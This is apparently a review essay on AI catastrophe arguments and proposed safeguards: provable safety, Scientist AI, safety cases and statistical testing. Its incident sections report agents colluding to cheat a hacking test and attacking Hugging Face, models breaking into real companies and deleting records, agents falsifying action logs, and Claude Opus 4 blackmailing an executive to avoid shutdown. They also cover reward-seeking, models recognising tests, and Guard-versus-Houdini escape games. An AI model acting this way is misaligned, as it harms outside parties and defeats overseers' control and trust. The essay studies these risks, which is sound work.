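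Landry and Ellen think that a built-in goal of protecting people would not prevent this. To enforce the goal, the machinery would have to detect its own side effects, predict where they lead and correct them, but its sensors and models could track only a tiny fraction of its effects on the world.

This is also where the argument is weakest. No control system tracks everything, but it only has to track enough. Ellen asks whether possible control exceeds necessary control, but his outline of the argument gives no formal reason why it must fall short. Selection also depends on differences that persist from copy to copy, and machines can compare each copy of a program with the original and discard any that differ. The human body holds back selection among its own cells for decades, although cancer shows that it can fail. The conclusion that extinction becomes certain "eventually" has the same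 gap as Yampolskiy's remark about security systems, since it follows only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. It also has little bearing on an AGI in a data centre that people build, power and repair.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann doubts that developers have a fixed target to align AI with. People's values conflict, their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want, and their views change over time, possibly because of AI itself. If daily users gradually accept AI making more of their decisions, a system could meet a standard that it helped to lower. Judging a system by its results doesn't help either. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Everyone would have thought it well aligned at the time, and it would be odd to call it misaligned decades later if transformers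 turned out to cause serious harm.

Großmann also argues that systems can do harm together even when each does what its owner wants. For example, two trading programs could crash a market together even though each worked as its owner intended. He cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations made up of several AI agents can become better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned.

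The claim about values is weakest for the most serious harms, because people who disagree about almost everything else still agree that AI shouldn't kill them, and a developer could aim for that without settling the rest. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified aims are achievable under restricted conditions. His claim about collective harm is more convincing, but much of that harm resembles pollution or a financial crisis, which people can notice and correct. The claim therefore supports regulation better than a ban. He concludes that AI safety is a task nobody will ever finish. If he is right, the world might never meet MIRI's condition for lifting a halt, which is that someone has solved alignment.

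### Models that aim to please the grader

There is now more evidence that models learn to pursue a high score than that they learn any other wrong goal. In the part of training called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the attempts. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model trained this way pursues what its developers intend or what it thinks the grader will reward. The two usually look identical, so they changed the model's beliefs to distinguish them.

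Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both further on invented documents. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model acted on the leadership's wishes, the second copy should have broken the promise more often.

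Instead, the grader's supposed preference made more difference later in training. In an earlier version of the model, the copy that thought the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty. In a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences about coding style, averaged over 14 coding tests. When they put two other parties in conflict, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

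Training a model to cheat made the effect stronger. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points in a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points in the ordinary version.

These results are striking, but the o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies give models before release. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 findings, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores without making it care about the grader.

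So it matters which kinds of training produce the trait. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations set out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

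For example, suppose a model gets 1,000 training attempts. If every attempt is the same kind of task, a habit that suits only that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets ten chances, but the habit of working out what the grader wants can still be rewarded in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts very rare. This is awkward for developers because varied training is both the usual way to make a model more general and the usual fix for mistakes like the one with the coin.

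### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of AI agents, each with its own practice target and a piece of hidden data to retrieve as proof of success. A mistake in the test made some tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They set up joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds obtained data from it and tried to get deeper access.

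The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked. They had no grievance against the company and mostly weren't after the answers, which they had already found a way to work out. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. Several recognised that the attack was outside their task. Großmann quotes one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained small falsified passages. They were trying to deceive the scoring program, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

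The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not look into how much damage the breach did. OpenAI has said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period METR studied.

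Anthropic's models have also attacked outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in hacking exercises. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the exercise had been connected to the real internet by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated parties but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model usually carried on. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

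Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It changed its mind after editing the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make the signs of a real internet clearer. The model then more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

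Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, ran commands on someone else's server, and accessed data it had no permission to see or had not paid for. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and rates these cases as much less severe than the earlier attacks.

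Other developers have had similar trouble. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models to the study.

Severe incidents still seem to be rare. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records of its models at work, it found no other case as bad as the four it already knew about. The search may have missed some, since Anthropic relied on Claude for much of the reading, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. And even a rare failure can happen several times when companies run a system hundreds of millions of times.

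### Evidence that alignment is improving

In the best-known alarming result of 2025, Claude Opus 4, working in a simulated company, read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. Within about a year, Anthropic had traced the behaviour to a likely cause, internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. The wider problem remains, because newer case studies from Anthropic describe agents altering records or hiding a code change in pursuit of aims their users didn't share.

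Anthropic's models have also improved on the behaviour behind the real attacks. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those two also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a separate test, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduces such reasoning. The 30% rate is still alarming, and it is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

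Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI offer the best evidence that good behaviour can extend beyond the situations used in training. They gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning. One trained only on the standard material, while the other had 5% of that material replaced with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They compared the models on 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

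In another version of the experiment, the special 5% was all conversations about health. That model improved on 17 tests that had nothing to do with health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models with the broader training to give bad medical advice, their behaviour in other areas also deteriorated less than that of the comparison model. These results are what we would expect if the reply about character is right, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that training can only produce a collection of narrow habits.

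They also report that OpenAI's released models have improved steadily on these traits, from o3 through GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while becoming much more capable. That counts against any simple rule that more capable models are less aligned. Openness to correction remains one of the weaker traits, though people would need it most if the others failed.

All of this evidence is limited because a model whose goal is to please graders will also try to do well on alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognising one of their set-ups as a test and choosing the answer that favoured the user. The scores alone can't show whether the improvements reflect better intentions or a better understanding of what testers want to see. Repeating the o3 experiment on OpenAI's two models, with and without the beneficial training, would be one way to find out.

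### From today's models to superintelligence

The incidents establish that current training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend, even at companies that are trying hard. They also lend modest support to the claim about resources, because agents that weren't seeking power for its own sake went after other people's credentials and infrastructure to pass a test. And they show that developers can miss serious misalignment before release, as Anthropic admits it did with Mythos 5.

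But the agents in these failures were trying to finish a task or get a good score, goals not much like those of the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls present misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a consistent drive to perform well in training and evaluations. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack volunteered to end their own runs early so that the others could learn from the result, which would be unlikely if they had a strong drive to survive. The behavior is also consistent with the agents sacrificing themselves for a shared goal, and a critic can argue that a group willing to do that may be more dangerous than a selfish one.

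The record also doesn't test the step from weak AI to powerful AI. None of these models had a realistic chance of taking control of the world, so neither their failures nor their improvement can show whether a superintelligence would try. This makes the last part of the critics' argument hard to refute, which is the complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The earlier parts are easier to check. The critics' case would have been weaker if reward-seeking had not grown during o3's training, and their opponents' case would have been weaker if lessons about health had improved only answers about health. The evidence so far supports both the critics' claim that training can instil the wrong goals without anyone noticing and their opponents' claim that deliberate training can improve a model's character.

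Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to study other dispositions. Developers might, for example, train a copy of a model to believe that nobody was watching it or that an escape attempt would succeed, and see whether it behaved differently. That would come closer than any ordinary test to the situation that worries the critics. But it would work only if people could still fool the model about its circumstances, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

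## Designs meant to be safe by proof or by lacking goals

A good test result is weak evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. One engineering response is to stop relying on tests and build a system whose design gives people a reason to trust it. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that the system is safe. Yoshua Bengio's main proposal is to build an AI without goals, so that it can't have the wrong goals.

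### A model, a specification and a proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare AI now with the early days of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They want AI systems to come with a numerical safety guarantee, which needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate it.

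Suppose a neural network runs a chemical plant where a gas tank may burst above 10 bar. Once a second, the network decides whether to open or close the tank's inlet valve. The world model assumes that the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second with the valve open and not at all with it closed, and that the gauge is wrong by at most 0.2 bar. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The engineers add a simple gate between the network and the valve, which keeps the valve closed for the next second whenever the gauge shows more than 9.3 bar.

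The verifier can now prove that the design is safe. If the gauge shows 9.3 bar or less, the true pressure is at most 9.5, so one second with the valve open can't raise it above 10. If the gauge shows more, the gate closes the valve and the pressure doesn't rise. A tank that starts at or below 10 bar therefore never exceeds 10. The proof holds whatever the network does, so nobody has to understand its weights.

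Without the world model, the verifier could prove that the gate sends the right signals but nothing about the pressure. Without the specification it would have nothing to prove, and without the verifier the engineers would have to hope they had tried enough cases. Even with a flawless proof, the tank could burst if there were a fire underneath it, because the world model assumes the pressure can't rise while the valve is closed. The network might also keep the pressure down by venting poisonous gas into a room full of people, which the specification doesn't forbid.

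Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the first kind of failure. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step a second and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the tank's guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. They therefore also want monitors that look for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over.

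### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code from software to physical machines. A chip would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that came with one. In one of the paper's examples, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all three checks. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) would face the same checks.

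This approach is attractive because a superintelligence could write both the program and the proof, and people would only have to trust the proof checker, which can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for general mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines long. Gumbau Mezquita objects that only an AGI could adequately supervise another AGI, so every supervisor would need its own supervisor. A proof checker helps with this objection because it doesn't need general intelligence.

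Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI. They use a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a powerful AGI may well find one. But a proof may exist that nobody has found, and a machine could be perfectly safe even if the shortest proof of its safety were too long for anyone to write down. Their argument shows that people without a proof can't be certain they are safe, which is much weaker than showing that they are in danger.

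### A predictor with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

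One part of a Scientist AI would devise theories to explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simpler or fit the data better. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one predicts that a new drug will kill a patient while the other predicts that it is harmless. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on the second theory and report no danger, but a Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of death.

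Bengio and colleagues think that both stages of today's training, imitating human writing and earning rewards, can instil unwanted goals. Imitation can do this because the writers had goals of their own, including survival. A Scientist AI would learn from records of who wrote what, and would judge separately whether each claim is true. If a character in a story begged for its life, the system would treat the plea as a fact about the story and not as an example to follow.

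Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers. An AI rewarded whenever its forecasts of bank runs come true might learn that predicting a run can start one. An AI trained only to explain a fixed set of past data would gain nothing by starting a run. The design therefore removes the kind of reward that made OpenAI's o3 increasingly responsive to its grader.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that this is unlikely. Their predictor works behind a guardrail, which asks it how much each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. To cause a serious harm, they argue, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. They prove that

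$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

They sort all possible predictors into groups with similar scores on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share in any group. Their example is a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gravely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each misjudgement and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10000}$, or $10^{-20000}$.

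That tiny number depends entirely on the misjudgements being independent. One mistaken belief, such as that people in distress usually exaggerate, could produce all 10,000 at once. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without that assumption, the case for a small $R$ rests on informal argument, because nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly in practice. A search for dangerous predictors could show that $R$ was too large if it found many, but it couldn't show that $R$ was small enough if it found none. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

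### Turning the predictor into an agent

People could supply the missing goals themselves, as Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 proposal. A simple program prompts the predictor to predict what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. The combined system pursues that goal even though the predictor still has none. Someone could build it without malice, because an AI that gets things done is worth more to most companies than one that only answers questions.

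Their defence is to have another copy of the predictor check each step. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software compares the forecasts with fixed safety limits before allowing the installation. Someone who wants an unguarded agent can still leave the check out. Bengio and colleagues accept that no technical measure can solve that problem alone, and also call for laws and treaties.

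As the 2026 paper acknowledges, a limit on each step also doesn't limit the total risk, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

The guard must also be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could fool it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that if the filter is equally capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. One possible answer is that inventing a plan and judging it are different jobs, so a trustworthy guard could still make use of an untrustworthy agent's plans. But judging a plan's effects on the world is much harder than checking a proof, so the guard might cost about as much to run as the agent.

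### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four tasks: discovering how to do a job, specifying what the program must satisfy, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought the last two were the hard ones. People had verified a small operating-system core called seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort". By late 2026 AI was writing computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so the hope that machines would take over the proving looks well founded.

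The proof, however, only connects the world model to the specification. Somebody still has to find out whether a fire could start under the tank, which deduction alone can't settle. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe. AI can help collect such facts and suggest better models, but a proof can't certify that a model is true.

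Yampolskiy quotes two doubts from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The first is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This objection is weak, because current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where computers operate, and Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification forbid a system from leaving those conditions. The second doubt, that any AGI people could prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing, is more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" if engineers try to build world models up from the laws of physics.

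People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier could then prove the system safe in every case. This would work for a tank whose operator can only press two buttons, but it works badly for an AI that gives advice. If readers might do anything after reading a message, any message might lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject them all. Narrowing the range safely requires an accurate model of human behaviour, which, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, would itself be an AGI.

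They reply that an AI can't carry out complicated plans reliably unless accurate world models are possible, so if AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, good enough models can exist. This is partly right, but a guarantee is harder to achieve because it has to cover every way in which things could go badly wrong, while a hostile AI only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to succeed.

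It is no easier to define formally when a chatbot's advice is harmful. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could use something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then find ways to prevent complaints without preventing harm. Sometimes it helps to specify the behaviour of a whole machine instead of each part. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian. This approach is most useful when the harm is physical and easy to measure.

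AI could help here too, for instance by finding cases where two proposed definitions of harm conflict, but people would still have to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues admit in their 2026 paper that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve alignment by itself. Their guardrail avoids the need for a perfect definition by using ordinary language and considering several possible readings, but this means its verdicts are estimates, which can't be checked like a proof.

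### Progress by late 2026, and the competition

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In November 2025 ARIA said it had dropped the machine-learning part of the programme because it expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, 2025).

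The new plan, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, dates the change to May 2026 and emphasises cybersecurity. Possible demonstrations, all still to come, include secure software, balancing an electricity grid and designing clinical trials. Secure software is a sensible place to start, because it is relatively easy to specify that nobody can log in without a password. It could also make hacking by AI much harder, but it is still a long way from a general-purpose AI with a safety guarantee.

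Scientist AI was also still being built in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio had launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop it. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but not a complete method. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying techniques only on short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

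If such systems work, they will have to compete with AI without such restrictions. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They argue that neural networks are uniquely good at learning, but that once a network has learned something, ordinary code can do the job just as well, and engineers can verify the code. This requires extracting what the network has learned. They concede that an AI able to do this for itself might already have to be an AGI, which could be too late, so they would rather have a second AI study the first one's weights.

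The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues can leave the network as it is, but its gate is cautious and sometimes blocks actions that would have been safe. This matters little for a tank, but a gate cautious enough to prevent every vaguely defined harm might block much of what a general-purpose agent's owner wants done. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall, because developers can reuse specifications and proof tools but must test each new model afresh. That is plausible for door locks, DNA synthesisers and chips that work only in permitted places. A company that skips the gate on its general-purpose agents would still have an advantage, at least until something went wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose a global standard that would require every provider of powerful hardware to run only programs that carry proofs. Enforcing it would require much the same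 worldwide control over chips as a ban on AGI.

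## How small the risk would have to be, and whether testing can show it

Engineers in other dangerous industries can rarely prove that nothing will go wrong, so they aim for an acceptable level of risk and gather evidence that the system stays within it. The second engineering reply to the critics is that AGI should meet the same kind of standard, since no technology is perfectly safe.

### Safety cases

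A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare, offshore platforms and high-rise buildings. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one common graphical format.

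The engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the others. Whoever is responsible for the system then has to decide whether to accept the remaining, or residual, risk. For the gas tank in the chemical plant, the safety case could include the formal proof about the valve, but it would also need inspection records for the gauge, figures on how often fires break out nearby, and a plan for evacuating the building.

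British regulation requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop adding precautions when the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues offer this principle as a response to the problem that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make the harm infinite. It doesn't help much unless somebody first chooses a limit. If extinction is infinitely bad, no precaution costs too much, and the company can never stop adding them.

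### Reactor limits and reactor accidents

The American goal for nuclear reactors is less than one case of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, per 10,000 years of operation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites this goal as a model for AI. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same figure for existing plants and one case per 100,000 years for new ones. Aviation has a stricter design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026).

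Nobody can watch a reactor for 10,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If a plant loses outside power once every ten years, and its backup generators fail one time in a thousand, it should lose both about once in 10,000 years. But multiplying these numbers only works if the two failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators.

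The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five of them have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This count leaves out several smaller accidents that melted some fuel, mostly at early reactors. Five damaged cores is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American limit of one per 10,000. But the three at Fukushima had a single cause, so it is fairer to count three accidents. At the permitted rate we would expect two in 20,000 reactor-years, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. The record is therefore compatible with the limit, but too short to confirm that reactors meet it.

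Core damage also doesn't always lead to disaster. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. After each accident, regulators could study what had gone wrong and change the rules. The critics' second premise is that nobody would get that chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

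The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to judge a risk of extinction with no record of past accidents. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread around the world.

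Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin analysed the problem in a classified report (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). For each temperature, they calculated how fast fusion would release energy and how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, so the reaction dies out.

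They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily, and the energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating a large enough region to that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Wiescher and Langanke point out that real bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

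The report dates from 1946, a year after the first test. Before the test, Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, had estimated that the chance of ignition was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In 1946 Teller and his co-authors still called for further work, because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found that it was less likely than the report had assumed.

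People often say that the physicists put the risk of the Trinity test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The figure comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in *three million*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, three in a million was the limit he set beforehand. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. The largest of these numbers is 90 times the smallest. Bethe later said there had never been such a probability, because ignition was impossible.

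The 1946 calculation couldn't have produced a figure like that, because a safety factor isn't a probability. If the physics was right, the atmosphere could not ignite. The risk was that the physicists had made a mistake, and the calculation didn't estimate how likely that was. American weapons scientists did make a serious mistake in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium would add little to a hydrogen bomb's yield. The Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had predicted. A calculated risk of one in a million means little if there is a one in a hundred chance that the calculation is wrong.

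### A similar number for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. A news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, says he thinks the companies should take responsibility for doing this rigorously. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he also thinks a method shared by several companies would create political pressure to comply. He estimates the danger at 90%.

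Engels, Tegmark and their colleagues tried to measure part of this probability by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company, and a third model decides what happens. The other two are the party game Mafia and a debate in which an AI judge is the Guard.

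They then estimated how often Guard would succeed if Houdini were 400 points stronger on a general rating scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each one lost. Guard could work in stages, with each trusted model vetting a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Guard's estimated success rate was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate result is little better than chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

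These figures are far from a Compton constant. The models were early by current standards, and they played villains because the prompt told them to. The games measure how often a guard would stop an AI that was trying to escape, but not how likely an AI is to try. Engels and colleagues say the method needs more realistic tests.

They also point out that a company runs the risk again with each new generation of AI. If the chance of losing control is 1% each time, the chance of still having control falls to about half after 69 generations, or after about seven if the risk is 10%.

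Navaie doubts that a numerical limit makes sense for alignment, because there are no long records of past failures, no agreed list of ways to fail, and no reason to expect the systems to stay the same. He would rather require stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the harm. His doubts are fair for any Compton constant that a company might publish now. Teller's group knew which two quantities to compare, but nobody has an equivalent for the goals of a neural network. Still, a company that published a number would at least let outsiders see and dispute its assumptions.

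### How many clean tests a limit requires

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of independent trials. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So if testers see no failures in $n$ trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The nuclear and aviation industries don't rely on testing alone, because their limits would take too long to confirm that way. Confirming the reactor limit would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, more than the whole industry has accumulated.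 Confirming the aviation target would take three billion flight-hours, which is more than 300 years of non-stop flying by a thousand aircraft.

An AI company could easily run three million trials, since it can test many copies of a model at once. But a limit of one failure in a million tasks isn't strict enough if the model will do 100 million, because it would allow about 100 failures. The trials also have to be independent, and testers may learn little more from a million slight variations on one question than from the question itself.

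The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one real job in a thousand gives the AI access to another company's servers, the AI always misuses that access, and no test includes it. Three million tests could then find no failures even though the true failure rate was one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit. New users, new tools and new versions of the model can all create situations that the tests left out.

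Testing shows even less if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Repeating the test would never have exposed this. Suppose an AI recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million clean trials, only the 30,000 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, so the upper bound is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The testers could calculate this bound only if they knew how often the AI recognises tests. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

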